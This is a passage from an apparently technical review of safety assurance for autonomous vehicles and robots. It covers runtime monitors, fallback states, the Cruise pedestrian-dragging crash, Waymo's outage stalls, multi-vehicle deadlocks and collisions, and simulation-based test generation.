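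Schneider and colleagues suggest that a car could adjust the parameters of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) in the same way. In the earlier RSS example, the following distance fell from 43 to 24 metres when the rear car could be relied on to brake at 6 metres per second squared instead of 4. A car that detects a dry road and sound brakes could use the shorter gap. If rain then starts, the car is 19 metres too close and needs almost ten seconds to restore the longer gap by driving 2 metres per second slower than the car ahead. It therefore has to widen the gap before the road gets wet.

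Schneider and colleagues accept that parts of the risk assessment may use AI that engineers cannot verify to the usual standard. They therefore want a simple last layer of defence that should hardly ever have to act. If the AI can also relax that layer's limits, an error in the AI weakens both the risk assessment and the last layer, so engineers would need to set a fixed bound on how far the AI can relax them.

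Adler told Britain's Institution of Mechanical Engineers that the approach works very well in simple environments such as warehouses, and that Hitachi planned to equip driverless forklifts with it. A warehouse operator can control who enters and how fast vehicles move, so success there is limited evidence that the approach would work on city streets.

Denney and Pai (2024), in *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance*, warn that trading safety against performance during operation can lead to practical drift. They describe an aircraft that taxis along the centre line of a runway, using a neural network to estimate its position from camera images. To free the runway sooner in good weather, an operator might allow larger deviations from the line. If nothing goes wrong, the operator may then loosen other protections, until the safety case no longer describes how the aircraft operates.

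A record without accidents would not reveal that drift has raised the risk. In Denney and Pai's example, the target is at most one sideways departure from the runway per million taxi operations. If drift had raised the true rate to ten times that target, an operator would still have a 90 percent chance of seeing no departures in 10,000 operations. Denney and Pai therefore also measure how often each protection fails, such as how often the software fails to disconnect a faulty neural network. These failures are more common than accidents, so they reveal the change sooner.

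### Adapting outside the operational design domain

Dynamic safety management chooses among conditions that engineers foresaw. *Formally Guaranteed Control Adaptation for ODD-Resilient Autonomous Systems* (Vázquez, Imrie and colleagues, 2026) uses a method called SAVE to address conditions outside the operational design domain (ODD). The paper applies SAVE to a simplified model of an autonomous ship among two types of crewed vessel.

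Engineers first divide the ODD into situations. For the ship, each situation combines the density of each type of vessel (none, low or high) with the shortest time to a collision (short or long), for 18 in total. Tests supply the probability of moving from each situation to any other or to a failure. A model checker, software that computes probabilities over all paths through a model, then calculates the chance of failure within the next 50 situations.

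At sea, SAVE updates the probabilities as the ship meets new conditions, such as faster vessels. If the chance of failure exceeds its limit, SAVE finds the most dangerous situation and blocks the ship from continuing beyond it, which in practice means a crash stop. It then recalculates and blocks further situations if necessary, up to four in the experiments.

Vázquez and colleagues tested 20 variants with randomly changed probabilities. A fixed controller broke the requirements in all 20, while SAVE found a controller that met them in 14. But the requirements were very loose. One only required the chance of a near collision over 50 situations to be below 95 percent. A ship with a 1 in 18 chance of a near collision in each situation would meet it.

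The guarantee also covers only the model. In the model, the ship cannot fail from a situation once SAVE has blocked it, so a stopped ship counts as safe even though another vessel could still hit it. The ship must also recognise which situation it is in. Vázquez and colleagues call the results preliminary and plan to test the method in a full simulation from an industrial partner.

### Runtime monitors and takeover controllers

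A runtime monitor checks during operation whether a system is behaving safely and whether the assumptions behind its safety case still hold. Aniculaesei and colleagues built the monitor for their mobile robot from the same models of the robot and its surroundings that they had verified at design time, so that it checks the assumptions their proof depends on.

A monitor can also switch control from the complex controller used in normal operation to a simple, verified one. In this arrangement, often called a Simplex architecture, engineers do not have to verify the complex controller, provided that the monitor switches in time and the simple controller can recover. The verified fail-safe manoeuvres of Pek and colleagues serve a similar purpose for a car.

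The monitor has to switch to the simple controller well before the system reaches its limit. Suppose an aircraft must stay within 5 metres of the centre line and is drifting sideways at 1 metre per second. If the takeover lasts one second and the simple controller then takes two more seconds to slow the drift steadily to zero, the aircraft moves another 2 metres. The monitor must therefore switch by the time the aircraft is 3 metres from the centre line.

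A cautious monitor will also interrupt safe operation. One that checks ten times a second and raises a false alarm in one check out of 10,000 would take over about 3.6 times an hour. Schneider and colleagues report that monitors that estimate a neural network's uncertainty have the same problem, because the uncertainty of a single output is often high enough to trigger a response. Combining several outputs reduces alarms but takes time.

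Engineers can check the monitor by ordinary testing and proof if it is simple enough. Its inputs are harder to check, and a monitor that takes its list of objects from the main system will miss any pedestrian the main system misses.

Even separate sensors may fail together. Suppose the main system and the monitor each miss one pedestrian in 1,000. If their errors are independent, both miss the same pedestrian once in a million encounters. But suppose all the misses happen in fog, which is present in 1 percent of encounters. Each then misses 10 percent of pedestrians in fog. If their errors are otherwise independent, both miss the same pedestrian in 1 percent of foggy encounters. That is one in 10,000 encounters overall, a hundred times as often as before. A monitor is most useful when it measures something the main system does not, such as the forces on the wheels.

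### Why stopping is not always safe

When a system can no longer continue its task safely, it needs a fallback. In some cars this is the human driver. Schneider and colleagues note that many people doubt whether this works, because a driver who has stopped watching the road may need more warning to take over than the car's sensors can provide. A car without a driver must reach a minimal risk condition on its own, usually by stopping.

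Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, points out that the term "minimal risk condition" overstates how safe the condition is. The industry's definition requires a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash, but not necessarily to the lowest possible level. A car that stops on a railway crossing meets the definition but may still be in great danger. An aircraft in flight cannot meet the definition because it cannot stop.

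A safer place to stop may also require abilities that the vehicle has just lost. Cruise, a driverless taxi company majority-owned by General Motors, matched the fallback to what still worked. A regulatory filing by Cruise (2024) lists five degraded states:

| State | What has failed | Fallback |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A harmless fault | Finish the shift |
| 2 | A tolerable fault in a safety system | Finish the trip under stricter limits, then return for repair |
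| 3 | Enough to put driving ability at risk | Pull over at the side of the road |
| 4 | Part of the main driving system | Slow gradually and steer away from places such as junctions |
| 5 | The whole main driving system | Stop quickly in the lane |

The scheme assumes that the car knows what has happened to it. On 2 October 2023, a Cruise car in San Francisco did not.

### The Cruise collision in San Francisco

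At 9:29 p.m., the Cruise car and a Nissan with a human driver were waiting side by side at a red light. After it turned green, a woman began to cross the far side of the junction against the pedestrian signal. She passed through the Cruise car's lane and stopped in the Nissan's lane because oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan hit her and threw her in front of the Cruise car. Koopman reconstructed the sequence from the analysis in Cruise's filing, which the engineering consultancy Exponent carried out for the company:

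| Seconds from the Cruise car's impact | Event | Speed of the Cruise car |
|---|---|---|
| −7.9 | The woman enters the crosswalk | 5.5 mph |
| −5.3 | She leaves the Cruise car's lane | 13.5 mph |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her | 17.6 mph |
| −0.78 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane | 18.4 mph |
| −0.25 | The software starts to brake and steer | 19.1 mph |
| 0 | The Cruise car hits her | 18.6 mph |
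| 1.78 | The car stops with her underneath | 0 |
| 1.83 | It starts to pull over, dragging her | Up to 7.7 mph |
| 5.8 | Wheel slip triggers a degraded state | Slowing |
| 8.8 | The car stops for good, after about 20 feet (6 metres) | 0 |

The car accelerated while the woman was in its lane because its software predicted, correctly, that she would leave the lane before it arrived. Koopman objects that California law requires drivers to slow down for a pedestrian in a crosswalk, and that the extra speed left less time to react to surprises. Almost five seconds before the impact, the predicted paths of the woman and the Nissan suggested that they might collide. But the software checked only whether either path crossed the car's, which amounts to leaving that possible collision out of the risk formula.

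Cruise described the first impact as unavoidable. Exponent wrote that it might have been unavoidable even if the software had reacted to the Nissan's collision, but also calculated that braking 0.78 seconds before impact, when the woman landed in the lane, would have prevented contact. A human driver could hardly have reacted that fast, and the software reacted half a second later than that. If the car had slowed when she became stuck in the next lane, it would not have needed to react as fast.

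The dragging had a different cause. After detecting a collision, the software used the last tracked positions of nearby objects to determine which side of the car had been hit. The lidars detected only the woman's raised leg, so the software placed her beside the car and classified the collision as a side impact. The car would have made an emergency stop and stayed there after a frontal impact, but its response to a side impact was to pull over to the outermost lane. It was already in that lane, but because of a map error the software rejected the position and kept the car moving.

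Exponent found no hardware or software malfunction. It also found that the software's failure to classify the woman consistently as a pedestrian did not affect the response, since the software treated every object other than a vehicle as a possible person. The software's error was in locating her. A side camera showed her legs throughout, but the software detected them only briefly and never tracked them.

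A separate monitor triggered the stop. As the woman's body resisted the car, one wheel turned at a different rate from the others, and the software entered a degraded state and stopped the car. The monitor relied on wheel rotation, which the mistaken object tracks could not affect, though it did not detect a person. Without it, the car might have continued for up to 100 feet (30 metres).

### Remote assistance and its limits

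Cruise also had contractors in Arizona who could help remotely. They connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, but by then it was already pulling over. Nobody was supervising it continuously, and the software did not wait for advice before moving the car. Koopman suspects that earlier criticism of Cruise cars for stopping and blocking traffic encouraged this design.

*Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) argues that Cruise could have avoided the dragging if the car had waited for remote confirmation, or if the company had kept a safety driver on board. The risk formula supports waiting if there is even a small chance that somebody is under the car, because moving could injure them terribly, whereas staying stopped blocks a lane for a minute or so. But a remote assistant can help only once the car can wait safely. The connection took five seconds,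 and a car going 13 metres per second travels 65 metres in that time.

The assistants also have to understand the scene and pass on what they learn. One saw the woman thrown onto the bonnet, but Koopman found no sign that anyone at Cruise called the emergency services. A bystander called them. Eight minutes after the crash, rescuers used the car's connection to ask the assistants to keep it still. Cruise's incident team first recorded the crash as a minor collision, and the first company-wide message about the dragging came at 3:45 a.m.

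Cruise did not point out the dragging when it met regulators later that day, and California suspended its driverless permits on 24 October. The company updated its software and recalled 950 vehicles. A law firm that Cruise hired concluded that the evidence it had reviewed so far did not establish that staff had meant to mislead regulators. NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, later imposed a consent order over incomplete crash reports. Cruise also agreed to pay $500,000 to resolve a criminal charge, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office (*Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*).

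The number of assistants also limits how many cars can get help at once. If each of 100 cars needs three minutes of help every four hours, an average of 1.25 assistants are busy at any time, so a small team is enough. But if a network fault or a street festival stops all 100 cars at once, most of them will have to wait where they are.

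## Several autonomous systems acting on one another

On 20 December 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo's driverless cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation from a remote assistant first. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. However, many cars needed remote help at once, which created a backlog of requests, and some added to the congestion while they waited. *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage* (Mijares Torres, 2025) describes cars standing in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing. Waymo eventually paused the service in the area and directed its cars to pull over and park.

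Such a backlog can grow from a small shortfall. Suppose the assistants can answer 40 requests a minute and 50 arrive. After half an hour, 300 cars are waiting, and a new request will take seven and a half minutes to reach an assistant. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the power cut also hit mobile networks. A car without a connection cannot get an answer.

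Statistics for individual cars can hide the danger that many cars will stall at once. If each of 500 cars is stalled 1 percent of the time, about five may be stalled at any moment. But if all 500 run the same software and stall for the same reason, the whole fleet stands still 1 percent of the time and could block ambulances across a city.

Some of the stalled cars in San Francisco blocked other driverless cars. According to a commentary from Stanford CIS, a centre at Stanford Law School, clearing such a jam may require freeing particular cars first, which is difficult if the software and the remote assistants treat each car as independent. Waymo responded by sending its whole fleet information about power cuts so that the cars could more decisively cross junctions where the traffic lights were out. A fleet-wide update can repair a fault in every car, but it would also spread any error it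 contained.

### How two careful cars get stuck

Driverless cars can also bring one another to a standstill when nothing around them has failed. Suppose two of them reach a junction without signals at the same moment, and each stops 2 metres short of the other's path. Both run the same cautious program, which makes a car wait for the other vehicle to go first. If the other vehicle has not moved after two seconds, the program treats its driver as giving way, and the car sets off. Both cars therefore set off together, take half a second to detect each other's movement, and then brake.

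| Seconds | What each car detects | What each car does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | The other car is standing still | Waits for it to go |
| 2 to 2.5 | No movement yet | Accelerates to 1 m/s |
| 2.5 to 3 | The other car is moving | Brakes to a stop |
| 3 to 5 | The other car is standing still | Waits again |

Each attempt takes three seconds and moves both cars half a metre forward, so after four attempts their front corners would touch. A rule for keeping clear of obstacles would probably stop both cars before that, and they would then block the junction. The program may work well among human drivers, because a driver who has not moved for two seconds is usually giving way. It fails here because each car treats the other as giving way, so both move at the same time.

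One remedy is to make the waiting time random. If each car waits between one and three seconds, the two still start within half a second of each other in 44 percent of attempts, but four such failures in a row happen less than 4 percent of the time. *Imagined Potential Games* (2024) proposes another remedy, in which a car plans as though the other agent wanted to stay where it is. The paper acknowledges that this is not guaranteed to work, because agents that decide independently may all apply the same remedy and get stuck again.

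### The MIT–Cornell collision

In November 2007, DARPA, the US military's research agency, held a race for driverless vehicles on a former air base in California. Eleven of them drove among one another and among cars with human drivers. Two of the robots made much the same mistake at a junction. MIT's vehicle, Talos, gave way to another robot, Odin. Odin stopped as it entered the junction, so Talos's software no longer predicted that it would arrive, and Talos set off. Odin set off as well, and Talos had to brake and swerve hard to the left.

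About half an hour later, Talos collided with Cornell's vehicle, Skynet. The two teams compared their logs, and *The MIT–Cornell Collision and Why It Happened* (Fletcher, Teller and colleagues, 2008) reconstructs the event from both sides.

Skynet reached the junction first and began to turn. Concrete barriers took up much of the lane as its software had mapped it, and a sensing error then added an obstacle that did not exist. Skynet braked, backed up and drove forward, then stopped again because its software still found no way through.

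Talos was behind Skynet and an officials' car that was following Skynet. A bug in Talos's map had made the lane 3 metres too wide, which let Talos drive round the officials' car to the stop line. Its software checked for traffic from the left, found none and planned a path round Skynet and back into the lane in front of it. While Talos was passing, a slight change in Skynet's sensor data made the way ahead look clear, and Skynet moved off. Talos turned right across Skynet's path, and they collided at low speed. Both vehicles were only slightly scraped and finished the race.

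Talos's software predicted paths only for objects moving faster than 3 metres per second. MIT's engineers had set this threshold high because a stationary wall can appear to move as a lidar drives past it. Skynet was moving at 1.5 metres per second, so the software treated it as a cluster of stationary objects. If Skynet had been moving faster than the threshold, the software would have marked the area in front of Skynet as forbidden, and Talos would have given way.

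Skynet's planner ignored Talos because Talos was outside Skynet's lane and did not obstruct the path ahead. Skynet's side sensors could not measure speed, and its forward sensors began to track Talos only one second before impact. By then Skynet had barriers on its right and Talos on its left.

Fletcher and colleagues conclude that assumptions in the two designs combined to cause the collision. Several of these assumptions had good reasons. For example, the speed threshold suppressed false alarms, and strict lane boundaries kept the vehicles away from oncoming traffic. Better vehicle detection would have helped but might not have been enough, because a vehicle that is about to move off can look just like a parked one. People allow for the possibility that a stopped vehicle will move. When Skynet paused in the road earlier in the race, an official drove up onto the kerb to leave it more room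 than was physically necessary.

### Testing several automated vehicles together

MIT's engineers could have found Talos's fault with scripted traffic only if they had thought of a vehicle that stops in a junction, backs up, waits and then creeps forward. Engineers can produce such behaviour without having to imagine it if driving software controls the other vehicles too. Huai, Chen and colleagues present DoppelTest in *Doppelgänger Test Generation for Revealing Bugs in Autonomous Driving Software*. It runs a copy of the same driving software in every simulated car. If two copies collide, at least one must have driven badly, so developers cannot blame unrealistic traffic. DoppelTest found 123 violations in Baidu Apollo, an industrial driving system, which the researchers traced to eight types of bug.

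EVITA, a newer tool, looks for scenarios in which cars keep changing their plans because of one another. Cavaleri, Gambi and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Testing of Interacting Autonomous Vehicles*, built it on NSGA-II, an algorithm that improves a group of candidates over many generations:

1. EVITA creates ten random scenarios. Each specifies the starting position, speed and destination of at least two cars, and the timing of any traffic lights.
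2. It simulates the scenarios with driving software in every car and counts the interactions. An interaction is a clear change in a car's planned path that a nearby vehicle, signal or sign probably caused.
3. It gives each scenario three scores, for the number of interactions, for how much their types differ from those in earlier scenarios, and for the number of cars, where fewer is better.
4. It prefers scenarios that no other scenario matches or beats on all three scores. From these it makes new ones by moving, adding or removing cars, changing the lights or combining the cars of two scenarios.
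5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 until the time runs out.

Scoring scenarios higher when they have fewer cars makes failures easier to diagnose, because an engineer can follow a collision between three cars much more easily than one among eight.

Cavaleri and colleagues used EVITA to test FrenetiX, a research planner, on five models of real highways and suburban roads, and Apollo on a city block with traffic lights and stop signs. They compared EVITA only with DoppelTest, which searches directly for collisions and broken traffic rules, and ran each experiment ten times. They sorted collisions into types by the combination of point of impact, relative speed and angle. With FrenetiX, EVITA found more types of collision than DoppelTest on every road and more collisions on all but one. With Apollo, EVITA found 53 collisions of 14 types, while DoppelTest found 30 collisions of 4 types.

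They explain this result by arguing that more varied interactions lead to more varied collisions. The Apollo figures fit that explanation poorly, because DoppelTest produced slightly more varied interactions there but found far fewer types of collision. Something else in EVITA's search may therefore have helped. EVITA kept its advantage even when it set the cars' initial speed to zero, as DoppelTest always does, so initial speed does not explain the difference.

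Tests with scripted traffic can miss collisions between automated cars. In one example from the same study, a car controlled by driving software avoids a scripted vehicle, but the two collide when the software controls both, with the same starting points and destinations. A scripted vehicle keeps to its path, so the tested car can steer into space that will stay free. A second automated car may steer into the same space. The example does not show how common such collisions are, and neither does the comparison with DoppelTest, in which both methods put driving software in every car.

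Tests with identical copies of a program can also miss faults. Suppose two cars approach head-on in a narrow street and their shared program always swerves to its own right. They pass each other safely. But if one meets another company's car that swerves to its own left, both move to the same side of the street and collide. The MIT–Cornell collision came from the interaction of two different programs, but neither EVITA nor DoppelTest mixed programs in its experiments.

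### Calculating what several agents could do

A search that finds no collision does not prove that none is possible. For simplified models, engineers can instead calculate reachable sets for all the agents together. *Verse* (Li, Braught and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that does this for agents with a limited number of modes, such as cruising, braking or changing lane. This gets harder with more agents because each one multiplies the number of mode combinations. Four cars with three modes each have 81 combinations, and ten cars have 59,049.

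Verse avoids listing them all by building an execution tree. The root contains the range of possible starting positions and speeds, and each agent's starting mode. Verse then calculates everywhere the agents could be after a short time if no agent changes mode. If an agent's rule for changing mode could apply somewhere in that range, Verse adds a branch in which the agent has changed. It checks the safety requirement, such as a minimum distance between vehicles, at every branch and repeats the process from there. If two agents could change mode at the same moment, it follows both orders.

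Verse spends no time on combinations that the agents can never reach. In a test with four cars braking in a line, it examined 11 of the 81 combinations. In its largest example, with seven cars, it examined 37 and finished in 90 seconds on a laptop.

In another example, two drones share two corridors, one above the other, and one drone changes corridor when it detects the other ahead. Verse proved that they always stay at least 1 metre apart. Li and colleagues then added a third drone and a forbidden zone. The drones still kept their distance, but the one that avoided the others could enter the forbidden zone by moving down, because its avoidance rule considered only the other drones.

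Verse's method is fast but makes its reachable sets too large. It stores each set as a box, meaning the lowest and highest value of each quantity, and this loses the connections between quantities. Suppose a car stops somewhere between 100 and 110 metres along a road, depending on when it brakes, and the car behind always stops 12 metres short of it. The second car then stops between 88 and 98 metres. A box built from these two ranges also includes the case where the first car stops at 100 metres and the second at 98, a gap of 2 metres instead of 12.

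This error builds up along a line of cars, because each car's braking depends on the one in front. In the braking test, the smallest true gap was about 12 metres however many cars there were. JuliaReach, an older tool, keeps track of the connections but took much longer:

| Cars | Gap Verse could guarantee | Time | Gap JuliaReach could guarantee | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11.1 m | 2 s | 11.9 m | 78 s |
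| 3 | 7.7 m | 6 s | 11.9 m | 243 s |
| 4 | 4.3 m | 22 s | 12.0 m | 447 s |

The distance Verse can guarantee between cars falls by about 3.4 metres with each added car. If this continued, the guarantee for five cars would be less than 1 metre, too little to prove that they meet the test's safety requirement, even though the cars would actually be as far apart as before. Verse's proofs are still correct when its sets are loose, because loose sets only add movements that cannot happen, but the looseness limits how many agents Verse can usefully handle.

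In Verse's models, agents affect one another only when they change mode. Li and colleagues point out that this excludes a car that continuously adjusts its speed to the vehicle ahead, as many cars do in traffic. EVITA can test complex driving software as it is, but cannot prove that the software is safe.

### What shared rules and messages add

Traffic rules prevent many conflicts. If the two cars at the junction both follow the rule that the car on the right goes first, one goes and the other waits. But if four cars arrive at once from four directions, each has another on its right, so they all wait.

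In *STCLocker*, Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2025) define a deadlock as a circle of vehicles in which each waits for the next. Their tool searches for deadlocks in simulation by changing routes and starting times so that several cars need the same space at the same moment. They tested Roach, a learned driving system, and OpenCDA, whose cars communicate and cooperate. In one deadlock on a motorway slip road, an OpenCDA car slowed down to merge behind another, which slowed down to let it in.

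The tool reported almost twice as many deadlocks for OpenCDA as for Roach, averaging 122.8 against 65.4. Cheng and colleagues suggest that OpenCDA's fixed cooperation rules are sensitive to the order in which the cars decide. However, when they reviewed the recordings, they confirmed only 48.2 deadlocks for OpenCDA and 46.4 for Roach. In randomly generated scenarios, they confirmed 21.8 for OpenCDA and 5.4 for Roach. It is therefore unclear how much worse OpenCDA is, but communication did not prevent deadlocks.

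Rules also help only if each car correctly predicts whether others will obey them. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) describes a simulated car that stopped at a green light and blocked a junction because it predicted that a car on the cross street would run a red light. In the same tests, a car in a roundabout relied on its right of way and repeatedly collided with cars that entered aggressively.

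Vehicles can avoid some of these predictions by sending each other messages about what they intend to do. Human drivers often use eye contact to learn this. The drivers in DARPA's race could not make eye contact with a robot, so they watched its front wheels instead. Fletcher and colleagues proposed that vehicles should start from very conservative assumptions about others and relax them when another vehicle transmits its intentions. They also warned that not every vehicle would have the equipment to do this and that some would send inaccurate data.

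A car that relaxes its assumptions depends on the messages. In the earlier example of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a car at 20 metres per second with a response time of 0.5 seconds needed a gap of 43 metres. If the car in front announces its braking by radio and this cuts the response time to 0.1 seconds, the gap can shrink to about 28.5 metres. But if the message is lost and the car must rely on its sensors again, it is more than 14 metres too close. Messages that only make a car more cautious are less risky, although a false warning can still cause needless braking.

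Engineers can also choose what happens when a message does not arrive. If a car may enter the junction unless the other objects, a lost message can cause a collision. It is safer to make the car wait for the other's permission, because a lost message then causes a delay instead. This rule can leave both cars waiting, so the cars also need a way to ask again.

Rules for handling lost messages do not protect against false ones. In *Computational Intelligence for Safety Assurance of Cooperative Systems of Systems*, Kabir and Papadopoulos point out that cooperating systems often come from different makers, that none has authority over the rest, and that each may have little information about how trustworthy the others' data is. They propose that every system carry a model of its own condition and share the results, so that software can assess the whole group.

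One example is a factory cell in which one robot drills a hole, another inserts a screw and a third tightens it. Each robot has the tools for all three jobs but can do only one at a time, and it reports which of its tools still work. The software then determines whether the robots should keep their present jobs, swap them or stop. In one hypothetical test, the first and third robots could only tighten, while the second could drill and insert. Every job had a robot that could do it, but no arrangement covered all three, so the software correctly stopped the cell. If a robot with a broken drill reported that it could still drill, the software could approve an arrangement that does not work.

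## Choosing and searching for test scenarios in simulation

Besides testing automated cars against one another, as EVITA does, developers use simulation to test a single car among human drivers, cyclists and pedestrians. A simulator can run thousands of tests overnight, but far more situations are possible, so developers have to choose which ones to test.

### What a simulation test contains

A simulation test needs a map, agents that move on it, the system under test, inputs for that system and a criterion for passing. Some tests give the planner a ready-made list of nearby objects with their positions and speeds. Others generate artificial camera images, laser returns and radar echoes, which the perception software has to interpret first. Object lists take much less computation, but a test that uses them cannot show that the car would have failed to detect a pedestrian.

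In software-in-the-loop testing, the driving software runs on ordinary computers, and the simulator calculates how the vehicle and its surroundings respond. In hardware-in-the-loop testing, the software runs on the computer that will go into the car, and engineers may also connect real brakes or sensors. This can reveal, for example, that the car's computer is too slow to produce plans on time. But real hardware cannot run faster than real time. Ten thousand 20-second runs take about 56 hours on one test rig, while 500 ordinary computers can finish them in about seven minutes, even running in real time. Developers can therefore use software-in-the-loop tests to search for failures, then repeat the important cases on hardware.

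A car cannot avoid every collision that others cause, so the pass criterion must be fairer than "no collision". The international standard ISO 34502, *Road vehicles* (2022), gives as an example the criterion that the system must prevent any accident a competent and careful human driver would have prevented. *Methods and Tools for the Engineering and Assurance of Safe Autonomous Systems* (Troubitsyna, Alvarez and colleagues, 2024) reports that experts at a seminar doubted whether anyone could build a complete model of such a driver for use before release.

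The simulator also has to check the criterion often enough. The University of York's *Using simulation*, a guide for factories where people work beside robots, warns that long time steps can miss brief events such as collisions. A 4.5-metre-long car travelling at 30 metres per second moves 6 metres in 0.2 seconds, so it could pass through a crossing cyclist between two checks that far apart.

### From a description to a single run

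Engineers describe scenarios at three levels of detail, which Hodge, Paterson and Alexander (2026), in *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios*, call functional, logical and concrete. A cut-in on a motorway could look like this:

| Level | Description |
|---|---|
| Functional | A slower car moves from the next lane into the lane ahead of the ego car |
| Logical | Ego car at 25 to 35 m/s, other car at 15 to 30 m/s, gap of 5 to 50 m |
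| Concrete | Ego car at 30 m/s, other car at 22 m/s, gap of 20 m |

Only the concrete scenario can run in a simulator. Suppose the ego car reacts after 0.5 seconds and then brakes at 6 metres per second squared until it matches the other car's speed. The gap shrinks by 4 metres before the ego car brakes and by 5.3 metres while it brakes. That leaves 10.7 metres, so the ego car passes the test. If the gap had started at 8 metres, the ego car would have hit the other car at a relative speed of 4 metres per second.

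The choice of ranges can therefore hide a failure. If the developers had set the smallest gap at 10 metres, every run at these two speeds would have passed.

### Known and unknown hazardous scenarios

ISO 34502 explains how to turn a general description of traffic into concrete tests. Engineers first state what the tests must show and define the relevant scenarios. They then look for risk factors, which make harm more likely or more severe, and derive critical scenarios that contain at least one of them. Finally, they choose concrete values, assign each test to a simulator or another test platform, run it and evaluate the results. The standard applies only to limited-access highways, so it does not cover a cyclist at a city junction.

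ISO distinguishes critical scenarios from hazardous ones, in which the automated system cannot prevent harm unless someone or something else intervenes. The cut-in at 20 metres is critical because a slower car suddenly appears ahead, but the ego car can avoid a collision without help. At 8 metres it is hazardous because only the other driver could still prevent the collision.

The analysis is based on the road, not a particular car, so other developers can reuse its results for the same kind of road. But it doesn't cover weaknesses specific to one system, such as a classifier that confuses bicycles with road signs. To find these, engineers need to analyze the system separately.

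ISO 34502 builds on ISO 21448, which covers hazards that arise even when no part has failed. Hodge and colleagues explain that ISO 21448 sorts scenarios by whether the developers know about them and whether the system handles them safely. Testing should find unknown hazardous scenarios, and developers should then fix the system so that it handles them safely.

A scenario can be unknown because nobody has tried a particular combination of listed factors, such as a cut-in at 8 metres on a wet road, or because a factor is missing from the list, as kangaroos were for Volvo. ISO recommends varying the details of known hazardous scenarios to discover others. This can find untried combinations of listed factors, but it will not identify missing ones.

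### What coverage can count

Coverage measures how much of a list the tests have included. Suppose an operational design domain (ODD) has ten features, such as weather, lighting and type of road, and each has four possible values. The number of tests needed depends on what the developers decide to count:

| Goal | Items to cover | Tests needed |
|---|---|---|
| Every value at least once | 40 | 4 |
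| Every pair of values at least once | 720 | A few dozen |
| Every combination of all ten features | 1,048,576 | 1,048,576 |

An eleventh feature would raise the last number to more than four million. Testing pairs is a practical compromise, but it can miss a failure that needs three conditions at once, such as a low sun, a wet road and a white lorry. Quantities such as speed and distance make the problem worse because they have no natural list of values. Ten quantities with ten values each give ten billion combinations. At 20 seconds per run, a thousand computers would need more than six years to test them all at normal speed.

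These counts cover how each test begins, but a dangerous situation may never arise during the run. The University of York guide therefore also recommends counting the situations that occur during the runs. In its example, a robot holds parts for an automatic welder so that workers can stay away from the welder. One hazardous situation is a worker coming within 1 metre of the welder while it is on. Engineers could vary the layout and the workers' speed in thousands of runs without this happening, and they would then have no evidence of how the robot responds to it.

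Such situations can arise more often when simulated people act with a purpose. Chance, Ghobrial and colleagues (2019), in *An Agency-Directed Approach to Test Generation for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification*, placed up to 20 pedestrians beside a straight road on which a car drove at 9 metres per second. They counted a test as effective if a pedestrian entered the car's path just far enough ahead for the car to avoid a collision. Pedestrians who waited until the car was near before crossing produced twice as many effective tests as those who acted at random. The car never braked or steered, so the experiment measured only how often the tests created the situation.

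Testing every item on a list does not show that the list is complete. Uber could have tested every pedestrian goal on its software's list without simulating a crossing like the one in Tempe. Troubitsyna and colleagues note that there is no standard set of scenarios for judging whether a developer's set is complete.

### Searching with a danger score

Most runs in a large set of tests are uneventful. Developers can find failures sooner if they score how close each run came to an accident and use the scores to choose the next run. A common score is time to collision, which is the gap divided by the speed at which it is closing. With the same speeds and braking as in the earlier cut-in, three starting gaps give these results:

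| Starting gap | Lowest time to collision | Smallest gap | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 m | 2.0 s | 10.7 m | Pass |
| 12 m | 0.9 s | 2.7 m | Pass |
| 8 m | 0 s | 0 m | Collision |

The first two runs both pass, so the pass results alone do not show which way to search. The score falls from 2.0 to 0.9 seconds, which suggests that a smaller gap is more dangerous. An optimiser is software that uses such changes in the score to find the inputs that give the lowest or highest score.

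An optimiser finds only the kind of danger that its score measures. If a car follows another at the same speed with a gap of 2 metres, the time to collision is infinite because the gap is not closing, even though any braking by the car in front would cause a crash. Developers may therefore need several scores.

EVITA searches for test scenarios with an evolutionary algorithm. Adaptive stress testing, which engineers have applied to aircraft, searches for the most likely sequences of events that end in failure. Bayesian optimisation suits slow simulations because it uses all earlier results to choose each new run.

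Awasthi, Imran and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Optimization applied for accelerated Virtual Validation of the Autonomous Driving Function*, used it to test a planner that follows or overtakes a vehicle on a straight two-lane highway. The planner treats its distance from the other vehicle as a strict limit, so no run ended in a collision. It could fail in two other ways, by driving off the road or by finding no valid plan at the start. The search worked as follows:

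1. The researchers chose three quantities to vary: the car's speed (5 to 25 metres per second), the speed of the vehicle ahead (0 to 20) and the distance between them (50 to 100 metres).
2. They chose a danger score. In one version, this was the car's greatest sideways distance from the centre line, with 3.5 metres as the threshold for failure.
3. They ran 15 scenarios spread across the ranges.
4. From the results, the software built a statistical model called a Gaussian process. For every untested scenario, this model gives an estimated score and an uncertainty, which grows with the distance from the scenarios already tested.
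5. The software drew one possible pattern of scores at random from the model and chose the scenario with the highest score in that pattern.
6. It simulated this scenario, updated the model with the result and returned to step 5.

The random draw in step 5, known as Thompson sampling, balances trying scenarios with high estimates against trying those with uncertain ones. Suppose the model estimates a sideways distance of 3.0 metres for one scenario, with a standard deviation of 0.2, and 2.5 metres for another, with a standard deviation of 1. A search based only on the estimates would choose the first scenario, even though its chance of exceeding 3.5 metres is only 0.6 percent, compared with 16 percent for the second.

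For comparison, Awasthi and colleagues simulated a full grid of 11 values for each quantity, which took 1,331 runs. The search needed fewer than 100 runs on average to find an example of each kind of failure. They then added the car's position in its lane, wind and road friction, which increased the grid to 19,800 runs. They report that the search was about a hundred times as efficient as the larger grid.

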